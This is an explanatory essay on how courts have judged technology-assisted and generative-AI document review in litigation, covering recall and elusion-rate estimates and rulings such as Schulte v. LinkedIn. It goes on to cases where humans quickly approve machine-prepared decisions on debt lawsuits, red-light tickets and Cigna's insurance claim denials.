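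Generative AI tools don't need a seed set. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* describes one of them, Relativity aiR. Lawyers describe in ordinary language what makes a document relevant, and a large language model compares each document with that description. The model returns a recommendation, the passages that support it and a reason. The tool's maker recommends testing the description on documents that people have already reviewed.

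Someone then has to choose a cutoff score. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (2012), Andrew Peck, then a federal magistrate judge in New York, gave an example in which documents scoring above 50 might include 97% of the relevant ones but make up only 20% of the collection. Lawyers might leave everything below 15 unread and weigh the cost of reading the documents between 15 and 50.

Finally, people read a random sample of the documents below the cutoff. The share of the sample that is relevant is called the elusion rate. If the rate is too high, or the sample contains something important, the lawyers can retrain the software and run it again. This is a real check, although people read only a small share of the documents below the cutoff.

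### Estimating what the software missed

Suppose that a company has 1,000,000 documents and the software selects 60,000. Lawyers read all 60,000 and find that 80% of them, or 48,000, are relevant. They then read a random 2,000 of the 940,000 discarded documents and find 20 relevant ones, an elusion rate of 1%. That implies that the software missed about 9,400. Recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found, is therefore

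48,000 ÷ (48,000 + 9,400) ≈ 84%

Another random sample of 2,000 might have contained 14 or 28 relevant documents. The 95% confidence interval for the elusion rate runs from about 0.6% to 1.5%, or roughly 6,000 to 14,000 relevant documents among the 940,000.

| | Low end | Estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elusion rate | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Relevant documents missed | 5,750 | 9,400 | 14,500 |
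| Recall | 89% | 84% | 77% |

If reviewers read 8,000 discarded documents and found 80 relevant ones, the range for recall would narrow to about 80% to 87%. At $5 a document, the extra reading would cost $30,000.

The parties in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al* (Peck, 2015), a lawsuit between mining companies, agreed on a formula for the size of such samples:

n = X²NP(1 − P) ÷ [M²(N − 1) + X²P(1 − P)]

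Here n is the sample size, N is the number of documents, P is the expected share that are relevant (0.5 if unknown), M is the margin of error and X is 1.96 for 95% confidence. A margin of two percentage points requires a sample of 2,395 documents from a collection of 1,000,000 and about 2,400 from a collection of 10,000,000, but each percentage point of the larger collection represents ten times as many documents.

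A search can also have a low elusion rate and still miss most of the relevant documents. Tradennick and Pickens point out that proving recall is particularly difficult when few documents in a collection are relevant. If the software had selected only 5,000 documents, 4,000 of them relevant, and the sample of discards had again contained 20 relevant ones in 2,000, the elusion rate would still be 1%. But the software would have found 4,000 relevant documents and missed 9,950, a recall of only 29%.

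The result also depends on who reads the sample. Suppose the producing party's lawyer takes a narrow view of relevance and counts only 10 of the 2,000 discards as relevant, while the requesting party's lawyer would have counted 30. Even if both are honest and accept the figure of 48,000, the first lawyer estimates recall at 91% and the second at 77%.

Recall also gives every relevant document equal weight. Peck noted in *Da Silva Moore* that one "hot" document in the final sample might require more training or a different search, while several that added nothing to the case might not. An employer could find 84% of the relevant emails and still miss the one in which a manager explained why no woman would get the promotion.

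### Is reading everything better?

In 2012 Peck called it a myth that full manual review is the gold standard, as many lawyers used to believe, and summarised the evidence against that view. The oldest study he cited, by David Blair and M. E. Maron in 1985, used 40,000 documents about an accident on San Francisco's Bay Area Rapid Transit system. Experienced lawyers and paralegals tried to find at least 75% of the documents relevant to each of 51 requests. They believed they had succeeded, but on average they had found 20%. The study shows that searchers can greatly overestimate how much they have found, which is a good reason to measure it. Because it mainly tested keyword searching, it does not show that people who read every document would do as badly.

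Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot found in 2010 that human reviewers agreed with each other only about 70% to 75% of the time. Two computer systems matched the original human review at least as well as a second team of people did. The original review also contained mistakes, so matching it doesn't prove accuracy. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack attributed only 5% of such disagreements to borderline documents, and most of the rest to human error.

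In 2011, Grossman and Cormack used data from a government-run series of search tests to compare TAR with exhaustive manual review. They concluded that TAR could be more accurate, and the TAR reviews required people to read only 1.9% of the documents on average. They warned that some TAR methods are better than others. These studies show that full manual reading is a weak benchmark, but none of them tested a large language model. A lawyer defending a generative AI review would therefore need evidence about that tool, ideally from a sample of the documents in the case.

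### Judges accept the software

*Da Silva Moore* appears to have been the first court decision approving TAR. Five women had sued the advertising group Publicis and its American public relations subsidiary, MSL, for sex discrimination in pay and promotion. MSL had about three million emails to search. Both sides agreed in principle to use the software but disagreed about how. Peck already favored the technology and had argued in a magazine article the year before that lawyers should use it in suitable cases.

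MSL's senior lawyers trained the software using a random sample of 2,399 documents and others found by keyword searches, all of which they had read. MSL proposed seven further rounds of at least 500 documents each, followed by a random sample of 2,399 documents the software had discarded. It agreed to show the women every non-privileged document it read during this process, including those it marked irrelevant.

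However, MSL wanted to review and produce only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, at a cost of $200,000. Peck called this a "pig in a poke" because nobody yet knew how many relevant documents ranked lower. In the invented example, reading 60,000 documents at $5 each to find 48,000 relevant ones costs $6.25 per relevant document. If the next 40,000 in the ranking contained only 4,000 relevant ones, each would cost $50 to find. A judge can decide whether that is worth paying only after the software has ranked the documents and someone has tested the ranking.

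The women objected that MSL's lawyers could not certify the production as "complete" and "correct" under Rule 26(g). Peck replied that those words apply to initial disclosures, which cover evidence a party may use to support its own case. He added that no lawyer could honestly certify a search of three million emails as complete, whatever the method. The text of the rule supports him, although Parker (2017), in *Winfield et al v City Of New York*, later paraphrased it as if those words also covered documents the other side had requested.

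The women also complained that MSL had not said how many relevant documents in the final sample would be too many. Peck thought it was too early to decide, since the answer depended on how important those documents were and what it would cost to find more. But a party that sets no limit in advance can look at the result and then decide it is good enough. A district judge rejected the women's objections in April 2012 on procedural grounds, without endorsing the technology more widely, according to *Judge Carter Adopts Magistrate Judge Peck's Order* (2012).

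In 2015, Peck wrote in *Rio Tinto* that it was now "black letter law" that courts would let a producing party use TAR. He added that judges should not hold it to a higher standard than keywords or manual review, because parties would avoid the software if arguments about it cost more than it saved. Equal treatment is fair as far as accuracy goes, but software can make the same mistake thousands of times. If it wrongly learns that messages from one department are irrelevant, it may discard nearly all of them, while a team of tired reviewers would probably miss some and find others.

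The opposite dispute arose in *Hyles v. City of New York et al* (Peck, 2016). Pauline Hyles, who was suing the city for discrimination after a demotion, wanted it to use TAR, but the city preferred keywords. Peck agreed with Hyles that TAR was generally cheaper and better, and would have liked the city to use it, but he refused to order it. He relied on Principle 6 of the Sedona Principles, influential guidelines on electronic documents, which says responding parties are "best situated" to choose how to search their own data. The city's results had to be "reasonable and proportional", but it did not have to use the best tool. If Hyles later found deficiencies, the city might have to search again.

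Judge Hand had been stricter with the tugs that lacked working radios, but he ruled after two barges had sunk. In *Hyles*, the city had not yet searched, and it could redo the search if the results were poor. Peck also accepted that Hand's approach could later apply, writing that TAR might one day be so widely used that it would be unreasonable not to use it.

### How good does the review have to be?

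These rulings set no minimum recall. Parties can avoid some of the uncertainty by agreeing on a test before the review starts. An example is a January 2018 order in an Illinois antitrust case about whether chicken producers had colluded to limit supply. CloudNine, a discovery company, reports that the judge appointed Maura Grossman as special master and issued the detailed order with her, covering cooperation, search technology and validation. *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (2018) required the parties to try in good faith to settle disagreements about recall and validation before taking them to Grossman.

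Some validation protocols also make it harder for a reviewer to favour the earlier result. They mix samples from different piles into a single set without showing which pile each document came from, so a lawyer who hopes for a high recall figure cannot apply a narrow view of relevance only to the discarded documents.

Without an agreed test, the requesting party may need luck to find errors in the other side's review. In *Winfield*, three Black New Yorkers challenged a city policy that reserved half the homes in some affordable housing lotteries for local residents. The city marked certain documents irrelevant and produced blank pages in their place, but a technical error let the plaintiffs read the text of five of them. All five appeared at least arguably relevant. The judge also ordered the city to justify its privilege claims for a sample of 80 withheld documents, and the city stood by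 its original claims for only 20.

Parker examined the city's account of its review in private. The city had trained the software on more than 7,200 documents over five full rounds and validated the results, and she found nothing wrong with the process. She also thought that 20 mislabelled documents out of 100,000 were too few to cast doubt on it. That comparison is misleading, because nobody had rechecked the 100,000. Five of the errors were found by accident and 15 in the sample of 80, so nobody could tell how many more the rest contained. Parker still decided that the evidence of human error justified giving the plaintiffs samples of non-privileged documents.

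A review can also hand over too many documents. In *Acciona v GVSDD*, a Canadian construction dispute, the contractor Acciona handed over 3,903,780 documents from a pool of about 16 million. The Greater Vancouver Sewerage and Drainage District had selected 224,367 from about 8 million. When the District ran its own software on Acciona's documents, it found only 1,714,099 unique ones. It accused Acciona of a "document dump", the practice of overwhelming an opponent with irrelevant documents, and asked the court to make Acciona clean up its document list.

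The argument was largely about precision, the share of selected documents that are relevant. Lowering the cutoff usually raises recall but reduces precision. If the company in the invented example handed over the next 40,000 documents in the ranking without reading them, recall would rise from 84% to 91%, but precision would fall from 80% to 52%. Nguyen's *The State of Document Dumping in BC after Acciona* explains that the British Columbia court treated precision as one factor and declined to set a benchmark. The court warned that demanding high precision could cost too much and lead parties to leave out relevant documents.

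The court dismissed the District's request in 2025. Gowling WLG's *BC Court Clarifies Standards For AI-assisted Document Production In Acciona v GVSDD* (2025) reports that there was no evidence that Acciona meant to obstruct the District or shift costs onto it, and that a party challenging a list should show a "dilatory and casual attitude to production". This resembles the tax case in which Kurt Olsen avoided a penalty because he had made an honest effort. Nguyen thinks it is still unclear how far good faith can make up for a deficient production.

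### Generative AI makes the final decision

*Schulte v. LinkedIn* applied this approach to generative AI in the summer of 2026. Subscribers to LinkedIn's Premium service had sued the company for monopolising professional social networking. On May 15, LinkedIn gave them 25 search strings that it would use to narrow its files and disclosed that it would run Relativity aiR on the documents that remained, 204,444 in all. When the subscribers asked for more detail, LinkedIn said it had used no seed set, that the AI's decisions on relevance would be final, and that people would check samples from each category.

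The subscribers did not challenge the use of AI for final decisions, but they asked Judge Laurel Beeler to stop LinkedIn from running keyword searches first, make it run the AI on the complete files of all 19 employees concerned, and order it to disclose its elusion estimates, error rate and number of human reviewers. Beeler refused all three requests in an order signed June 30. She treated the tool as a form of TAR, and the parties' existing agreement required them to disclose only that they were using TAR.

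The keyword searches matter because two imperfect filters can miss more than either one alone. If LinkedIn's search strings caught 80% of the relevant documents and the AI found 84% of those, overall recall would be 67%. A sample of the AI's discards would not reveal the documents that the keywords had removed. But the subscribers had not argued that any of the 25 strings was too narrow. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes Beeler's reasoning that their concern might have been justified if they had argued this. She also noted that two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, and told the parties to discuss the search strings.

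Peck, now in private practice, calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on relevance. He describes it in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (Peck, 2026) as an extension of *Da Silva Moore*. The decision is weak precedent on the technology's accuracy, which nobody in the case disputed and Beeler did not rule on. It also doesn't bind other courts. Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal was more guarded in *Gormsen v. Meta* in December 2025. According to ComplexDiscovery, it considered AI acceptable as a supplement to human review under rigorous checks, but questioned whether language models could handle such a complex case.

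### Who gets to see the measurements?

Lawyers call an inquiry into how the other side searched its files "discovery on discovery". Beeler followed an earlier ruling that judges should allow it only if the requesting party shows a specific deficiency, because it seldom bears on who should win the case and is rarely worth the cost. In *Winfield*, Parker also reasoned that judges expect lawyers, as officers of the court, to follow the rules, and that details of a review may reveal their strategy. She added that the producing party knows its own files better than a judge does, and that the law requires reasonable steps, not perfection. She would make an exception for gross negligence, or if a party failed to produce a specific document known or likely to exist.

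Some lawyers also argue that one number is weak evidence of a review's quality. *Discovery Ruling Shows How Extant Rules Mesh With AI Tools* (Davies, Wenzel and Guruli, 2026) describes judges' restraint as "confidence in the workflow as a whole, rather than indifference to accuracy". *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) adds that generative AI needs no special rules because it is another prediction engine in a familiar process.

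But the process earned its reputation partly through measurement. When Peck declined in *Rio Tinto* to decide whether parties must share their seed sets, he pointed out that a requesting party could check the review in other ways, such as by estimating recall or sampling the discarded documents. The LinkedIn subscribers asked for similar estimates but could not get them. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, think sampling and validation made LinkedIn's review defensible, but the subscribers never learned the results of those checks.

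Requiring the other side to show a deficiency first is close to circular. An elusion rate comes from documents that only the producing party can see, and under *Schulte* the other side has to find a gap before it can ask for the rate. An employee who sues may remember an email that the employer did not produce, or the production may include a reply without the message it answers. Customers who have never worked for the company have fewer ways to find a gap.

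A company that has already estimated its elusion rate can send the figure to the other side at almost no cost. The stronger objection to disclosure is that it would start further arguments about who read the sample and how they defined relevance. Those arguments could be expensive, but they concern real weaknesses in the estimate, as the narrow and broad readings of 2,000 discards showed. Under the cheaper compromise in *Winfield*, the judge examines the method in private and the opponent gets some of the discarded documents.

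Parties can also agree at the start to share measurements. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) contrasts *Schulte* with *James v. Cerebras Systems*, a case in the same federal district in which both sides agreed to disclose their AI prompts, validation calculations and elusion rates. Minerva26 advises lawyers to negotiate such terms early, while they still have leverage. Such agreements work best when each side has many documents and wants to check the other's search. A large company facing individual customers has less reason to agree.

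### Privileged documents sent by mistake

Reviewers also have to hold back privileged documents, such as confidential legal advice. Suppose 1,000 of the 48,000 relevant documents are privileged and reviewers catch 98% of those. The other side would receive the remaining 20, and the client could lose the right to keep them confidential.

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), disclosing privileged material in a federal case does not waive the privilege if the disclosure was inadvertent and the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it and promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. The Judicial Conference Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Explanatory Note on Evidence Rule 502* (2007) gives widespread complaints about litigation costs as one reason for the rule. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, courts deciding what was reasonable may consider the deadline, the number of lawyers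 and hours, the size of the production, the share that was privileged and whether the reviewers used sophisticated software.

This is also a test of the process, since a reasonable review can let some privileged documents through. But sending an opponent a lawyer's advice by mistake hurts a company, so it has its own reasons to look for that error, whereas it may gain when its software misses an email that would have helped the opponent. A company that wants a privileged email back also has reason to tell the judge how it reviewed the documents and what its tests found. Under *Schulte*, by contrast, it can withhold its elusion rate until the other side finds a gap.

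## When does a quick approval fail to count as a decision?

A lawyer who certifies a document production vouches for the search and doesn't have to have read every document. Other rules require a particular kind of person to decide each case. Only a lawyer can sign a lawsuit for a client, only an officer can issue certain traffic tickets, and in California only a clinician can deny treatment as medically unnecessary. If software prepares thousands of these decisions and the person approves them with a click, a court may have to ask whether that person actually made them.

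People have challenged quick approvals even when the machine may well have been right. Luis Torres Jimenez admitted turning right on a red light in Florida, but argued that the ticket was invalid because a private company had screened the video first. Daniel Bock had run up a credit card debt, but still won a case against the law firm that sued him for it.

### Four seconds on a debt claim

Midland Funding bought Bock's debt and hired Pressler and Pressler, a New Jersey law firm, to collect $8,021.57. *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP* (McNulty, 2014) describes how the firm turned Midland's data into a lawsuit.

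Midland sent the firm basic details such as Bock's name, address and balance. Non-lawyer staff checked that nothing was missing. An outside vendor then ran a "scrub", an automated check for debtors who were dead, bankrupt or without a verifiable address. The firm's computers ran a second scrub, which also looked for debtors who had hired a lawyer or no longer owed anything. The firm sent Bock a letter and waited 35 days. More non-lawyers checked whether the time limit for suing had passed and then filled in a standard one-page complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit.

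Ralph Gulko was the only lawyer who saw the complaint against Bock. One of his two screens showed the complaint, and the other a summary of the data with any warnings from the earlier checks. If the two matched and nothing looked unusual, he typed "GD", for "good", and the computer added his electronic signature. He reviewed 300 to 400 complaints on an average day. On October 20, 2011, he reviewed 673 and rejected 10. Bock's file was open for four seconds, according to computer records. At that pace, reviewing all 673 would have taken about 45 minutes.

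Nobody at the firm had looked at Bock's card agreement or the document transferring the debt to Midland, although the complaint began with the claim that Midland owned the account. The form also contained an error that made the bank sound like the defendant.

Bock sued under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, which bans false, deceptive or misleading ways of collecting a debt. The Act does not order lawyers to review complaints. McNulty reasoned that a lawyer's signature implies that a lawyer has looked into the case, so a lawyer who signs without doing so misleads the debtor, even if every statement in the complaint is true. Before signing a collection complaint, a lawyer must have

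1. drafted it or carefully reviewed it, and
2. made a reasonable inquiry, sufficient to form a good-faith belief that the facts and the law support the claim.

The second part follows New Jersey's version of Rule 11. McNulty wrote that "whatever reasonable attorney review may be, a four-second scan is not it". He did not object to automation, and he accepted that reasonable people could disagree about how much review is enough.

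The firm called its standardised method the "secret sauce" that gave it an edge over competitors. But a slower method would have added little to the cost of each case. Five minutes on each of 673 complaints would take 56 hours. If a lawyer's time cost $120 an hour, that would add $10 per complaint, compared with a demand for $8,000.

The Act makes no exception for lawsuits, so McNulty rejected an objection he took more seriously. It was that the Act should perhaps apply only to what collectors do before a case is in court, since the judge and the court's own rules can deal with a careless lawyer after that. A court may also see little of a dispute, as in the debt case, which Bock settled for $3,000 on the day set for trial, so no judge had to decide whether Midland owned the account.

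Pressler appealed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Trade Commission sided with Bock, arguing that suing without a meaningful review is deceptive, according to the bureau's summary, *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*. But the appeal judges never ruled on that point. In May 2016 the Supreme Court decided in *Spokeo v. Robins* that a breach of a statute does not entitle someone to sue in federal court unless they also suffered a concrete injury. The appeal court sent Bock's case back in July 2016 to settle whether he had such an injury, according to *Bock v. Pressler Returns; Court Rules Again for Plaintiff*, an article from the debt-collection news site insideARM. The trial court ruled for Bock again in May 2017.

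The two-part test comes from a trial court, so it does not bind other judges. The Supreme Court tightened the injury requirement in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), so a debtor who owed the money and would have lost anyway may now find it harder to bring a claim like Bock's in federal court.

### Which documents must the lawyer read?

An earlier ruling, *Miller v. Upton, Cohen & Slamowitz* (2009), was more specific about what a reasonable inquiry involves. Miller had not paid a charge account at the department store Lord & Taylor. The law firm that sued him had thorough automated checks, and another firm had already reviewed the information, but the lawyer who signed the complaint had not opened Miller's file. As McNulty summarises the ruling, Judge Roslynn Mauskopf held that the lawyer should at least have read the credit card agreement and the store's records of its own collection attempts.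 She held that it was not enough to have basic details, which she likened to "name, rank, and serial number", and that the lawyer could not rely on a paralegal or another lawyer to do the review for him.

With a list of required documents, a firm knows what to do and a court has something to check. But the list can also require work that achieves nothing. A store probably uses the same agreement for thousands of customers, and a lawyer who has read it once will learn little from reading it again for each of them. McNulty did not adopt Mauskopf's list. He wrote that he might have given less weight to the four seconds if Gulko had learned the contents of the agreement and the transfer some other way. Even then, somebody would have had to check that Bock's account was among those Midland had bought.

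### Letters that no lawyer had read

In 2018 the CFPB lost a case against Weltman, Weinberg & Reis, an Ohio law firm whose lawyers had not spent even four seconds on each account. Between July 2011 and October 2017, the firm sent 4.2 million letters demanding payment, each with the words "ATTORNEYS AT LAW" below the firm's name. The firm admitted that its lawyers did not review every account, or form a view on whether a debt was valid, before a letter went out.

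Nugent (2018), in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Weltman, Weinberg & Reis Co., L.P.A*, found that the lawyers were "meaningfully and substantially involved". They vetted the firm's clients, sampled documents from the accounts, wrote the template for the letters and set the criteria for screening accounts. They also wrote and enforced the policies for the rest of the staff, and the firm ran regular audits. This was process-level review. Spending five minutes on every letter would have taken each of the 20 to 25 lawyers in the consumer collections department more than 2,200 hours a year.

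The evidence on whether the letters misled anyone was mixed. In a survey by the CFPB's expert, a marketing professor, 40% of consumers shown the letter thought a lawyer had reviewed the account, compared with 20% of those shown a version without "attorneys at law". The advisory jury found that the letter was misleading in some way, but that the CFPB had not proved a lack of meaningful involvement by lawyers. Nugent accepted only the second finding and did not find the expert credible. The expert had not designed the survey's software or interviewed anyone, but claimed to have been "meaningfully involved" because he supervised the people who did, an argument much like the law firm's own defence.

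The rulings on Pressler and Weltman are compatible because a letter and a lawsuit imply different things about a lawyer's involvement. In its letter, Weltman told people that a creditor had placed their account with the firm. It did not mention legal action or claim that a lawyer had reviewed the account, and no individual lawyer signed the letter. In a lawsuit, a lawyer signs the complaint and certifies having made an inquiry. The consequences also differ, since a person can answer a letter by disputing the debt and asking for proof but can lose a lawsuit by default if they ignore it. Weltman itself required a lawyer to review an account before the firm sued.

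Other courts have been stricter about letters. McNulty describes *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), in which a lawyer had approved a form letter and the computer procedure that sent out about a million copies a year bearing a reproduction of the lawyer's signature. An appeal court held that the letters were misleading. In *Nielson v. Dickerson* (2002), a lawyer looked at nearly every account for a few seconds, and another appeal court called this a "veneer" of compliance. That lawyer lost even though a firm whose lawyers skipped the accounts won. The difference seems reasonable because a glance at a balance catches very little, whereas a lawyer who finds a fault in the scrubbing criteria can stop thousands of wrong letters.

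To give collectors a clearer rule for lawsuits, the CFPB proposed a safe harbour in 2019 as part of Regulation F, its detailed rules on debt collection. A law firm would have been safe from claims of this kind if a lawyer personally drafted or reviewed the complaint and personally reviewed the information supporting it. This was close to McNulty's test and had the same uncertainty about how much reading is enough. The CFPB left the safe harbour out of the final rule in 2020, so firms still have to work out the standard from cases like these.

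### Red-light cameras in Florida

A 2010 Florida law lets trained officers issue tickets based on images from red-light cameras, and allows a city's agent to "review" the images first. Many cities hired the same company, American Traffic Solutions, and drivers argued that the company was deciding whom to prosecute.

In the first major ruling, *City of Hollywood v. Arem* (2014), a Florida appeal court threw out a driver's red-light ticket because the camera company chose which images to send, and the officer who clicked "accept" "merely acquiesces" in its choice. The company then printed the ticket with the officer's electronic signature, and the officer never saw the finished document.

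Two other appeal courts upheld almost identical arrangements in 2016. Wallace (2016) describes the process in *City of Oldsmar and Pamela Jo Bondi v. Tammy Vo Trinh*. The camera takes two photographs and a 12-second video. A company employee checks that the images show one vehicle with a legible plate, then applies the city's written rules, rejecting a video of a funeral procession or of a driver whom a flagman waves through. The employee sends anything doubtful to the city, on the principle "when in doubt, send it out". The company audits each employee's sorting 30 times a week, and the city can also look at the rejected images.

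Jeanette Castro, a police officer with 13 years' experience, had approved the ticket in Jimenez's case. In court, she went through the video and pointed out that the light had been red for 5.7 seconds when the car turned at a junction marked no turn on red. Logue (2016), in *State Ex Rel. City of Aventura v. Jimenez*, upheld the ticket on four conditions. The company's sorting followed strict rules that left it no real discretion. The company passed all close calls to the police. An officer decided whether there was probable cause, meaning enough evidence to issue a ticket. An identified officer carried out a "full, professional review" and did not simply go along with the company.

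The evidence might explain why the cases came out differently. The click cannot, because officers in Aventura click the same kind of button as the officer in *Arem*. Wallace points out that nobody from the company seems to have explained the system to the court in *Arem*, which relied on the wording of a contract. Wallace also doubts that the court established as a fact that the officer failed to review the images independently. In the two later cases, witnesses described what people actually did.

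In 2018 the Florida Supreme Court sided with the cities. It held that a company may sort images under a city's written guidelines and review them for any purpose short of deciding whether there is probable cause. It approved the results in both later cases and rejected *Arem* to the extent that it conflicted with this ruling. By then Jimenez had dropped the argument that the city had unlawfully delegated police power, so the court was mainly deciding what "review" meant. It did not repeat Logue's demand for a full, professional review, so a city that wanted to give its officers less time per image could try to argue that the demand no longer applies.

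It also matters which images skip police review. Each month, the company sent Aventura's police about 5,000 images and set aside 3,000. If it set an image aside by mistake, the driver escaped a fine. An appeal court judge compared Jimenez's complaint about this to a speeding driver's objection that other speeders got away. The company could do a driver real harm only by passing on a bad image, and an officer still had to look at that image.

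### 1.2 seconds per claim

Cigna, an American health insurer, used a similar process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It compares the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. Claims that match Cigna's criteria can go through quickly, and the rest go to a doctor employed as a medical director, who can approve a denial.

Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in the ProPublica news investigation *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, reported that Cigna's doctors rejected claims without opening patients' files. A former Cigna doctor told them, "We literally click and submit." Patients sued that July, alleging that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That would total 100 hours. Courthouse News Service's *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health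 claims* (2025) repeats ProPublica's finding that one doctor could deny as many as 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at that speed.

Cigna disputes much of this. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and described it as a way to handle common, low-cost tests and treatments. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said that a medical director looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, and could reverse the denial on appeal if the patient or doctor supplied more information.

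Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. In asking for the case to be dismissed, the company argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors operated PxDx. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected the argument. Judge Dale Drozd wrote that the wording did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also refused to dismiss a claim based on a California statute that allows only a licensed physician or other competent clinician to refuse care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that if the 1.2-second figure was right, the doctors could not even supervise the algorithm.

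Drozd was ruling on the patients' allegations, which a judge must assume to be true at that stage. He dismissed the claim for the unpaid benefits because, as Courthouse News Service explains, the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. He also dismissed all the remaining claims of three of the six patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. A Cigna medical officer had testified that every PxDx denial produces a particular letter and that there were no such letters for these three, and the patients offered no evidence to the contrary.

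The surviving claims concern how Cigna made its decisions. The patients can seek an order stopping Cigna from using PxDx this way, even though they have not shown that their plans covered the treatments. A patient can therefore have a right to a doctor's decision even if the plan does not cover the treatment.

The case is moving slowly. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on August 24, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, partly using technology-assisted review. The patients were due to ask on October 29, 2026 for permission to represent everyone in the same position, and Cigna's response is due in January 2027. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027, and it could establish how long the doctors really spent. A parallel case, *Snyder v. Cigna*, is under way in Connecticut. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth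 AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reports that a similar case about UnitedHealth's nH Predict algorithm, filed in 2023, has survived a major challenge and that the company has had to turn over internal information.

Some states have legislated without waiting for these trials. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI or other software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and requires a licensed clinician to make that decision. An insurer's software must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on group data. A 2025 Texas law prohibits using automated systems to make adverse decisions, even in part. Arizona's law, which took effect in mid-2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment.

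California's older statute already allowed only clinicians to make these denials, and Cigna's defence was that clinicians had made them. An insurer could use the same defence under SB 1120, which sets no minimum review time and does not define what counts as making a decision. Arizona's wording makes that defence harder, because a doctor who approves a batch without looking at the cases is hardly using independent judgment on each one. Federal law also keeps state insurance laws from governing plans that employers fund themselves.

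### What can each kind of evidence prove?

Courts have relied on much the same evidence in all three settings.

| System | Time per case | What the approver saw | Share rejected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressler's lawsuits | 4 seconds for Bock | Complaint and data summary | 1.5% on one day | Not enough |
| Weltman's letters | None for most | Samples and procedures | Not applicable | Enough for a letter |
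| Aventura's tickets | Not reported | Photographs and video | 30–35% | Enough |
| Cigna's denials | 1.2 seconds on average, disputed | Codes and policy, according to Cigna | Not reported | Undecided |

Review time is most useful for proving what a reviewer did not do. The main text of the complaint against Bock is about 70 words and takes around 17 seconds to read at an ordinary speed. Gulko knew the form, so four seconds may have been enough to compare a name and a balance on two screens, but he could not have investigated anything. An officer who approved a ticket after three seconds could not have watched a 12-second video at normal speed. A long review time proves much less, because a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else.

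An average review time doesn't show how long a doctor spent on each claim. A doctor who studied one claim for two minutes and approved 99 others in a single click would average 1.2 seconds per claim, and so would a doctor who glanced at each of the 100 for about that long. The first doctor made one real decision, while the second may have made none. Cigna's patients would need records of individual claims to tell the two cases apart, but an average that low would be damaging to Cigna in either case.

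A short look may be enough if the person has already done the work. A lawyer who spent a week on a case might sign the final complaint in four seconds. So it matters who did the earlier work and whether it covered the question being decided. Pressler's scrubs could confirm that Bock was alive and not bankrupt, but not that Midland owned the debt. Weltman's lawyers had designed their firm's checks, and the letters made no claim that depended on a lawyer having studied each account.

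Cigna could make an argument similar to Weltman's, that its doctors made the medical judgment in advance. If they had studied the research and concluded that a certain test is never useful for a certain diagnosis, reading each patient's file might add nothing. The argument is weaker when a rule has exceptions. Under the policy Kisting-Leung relied on, an ultrasound counts as medically necessary for a woman at increased risk of ovarian cancer, and a diagnosis code may not show that risk. Even a rule that was always medically correct might not satisfy a plan that promises a medical director's decision, since patients could reasonably take that to mean a decision about their own case.

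A log of the documents a reviewer opened can settle some disputes. If nobody opened the document transferring the debt or learned of the transfer another way, nobody had grounds to certify that Midland owned the debt. But the log does not show that anyone read the documents. If courts treated it as sufficient, firms could pass by having software open the right files in the right order.

Formal authority to refuse is even weaker evidence that a reviewer made a decision. Aventura's contract stated in capital letters that the decision to issue a ticket belonged solely to the city's employee. A clause like that establishes only that the reviewer may refuse. Gulko was also free to refuse, and did so ten times that day. The court in *Arem* accepted that officers had to approve every ticket, but still thought they were acquiescing.

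Rejection rates can show whether reviewers use their authority, but they also depend on which cases reach the reviewer. Logue cited the 30% to 35% of images that Aventura's officers rejected as a sign that their review was "far from a mere rubber stamp". But the company had orders to pass on every doubtful image, so the officers had many weak cases to reject. Pressler's checks were supposed to remove weak cases before Gulko saw them, and if those checks worked well, even a very careful lawyer would have rejected few. Some of Gulko's ten rejections may also have come from warnings that the computer had already placed on the second screen.

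A rejection rate also doesn't show whether the reviewer rejected the right cases. Suppose 20 of 1,000 prepared decisions are wrong. A reviewer who finds and rejects all 20 has a rejection rate of 2%, but so does one who rejects 20 at random and on average catches fewer than one of the wrong decisions. To tell the two reviewers apart, a court would need someone to re-examine a sample of the cases and work out the right decisions.

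## How do regulators define meaningful human involvement?

In the debt and insurance cases, someone had promised or implied that a qualified person would decide. In data protection law, by contrast, the amount of human review determines which rules apply. European law restricts significant decisions that software makes by itself, and imposes much lighter requirements on companies whose software only helps a person decide. Companies therefore gain by claiming that a person was involved, and regulators have had to define how much involvement is enough.

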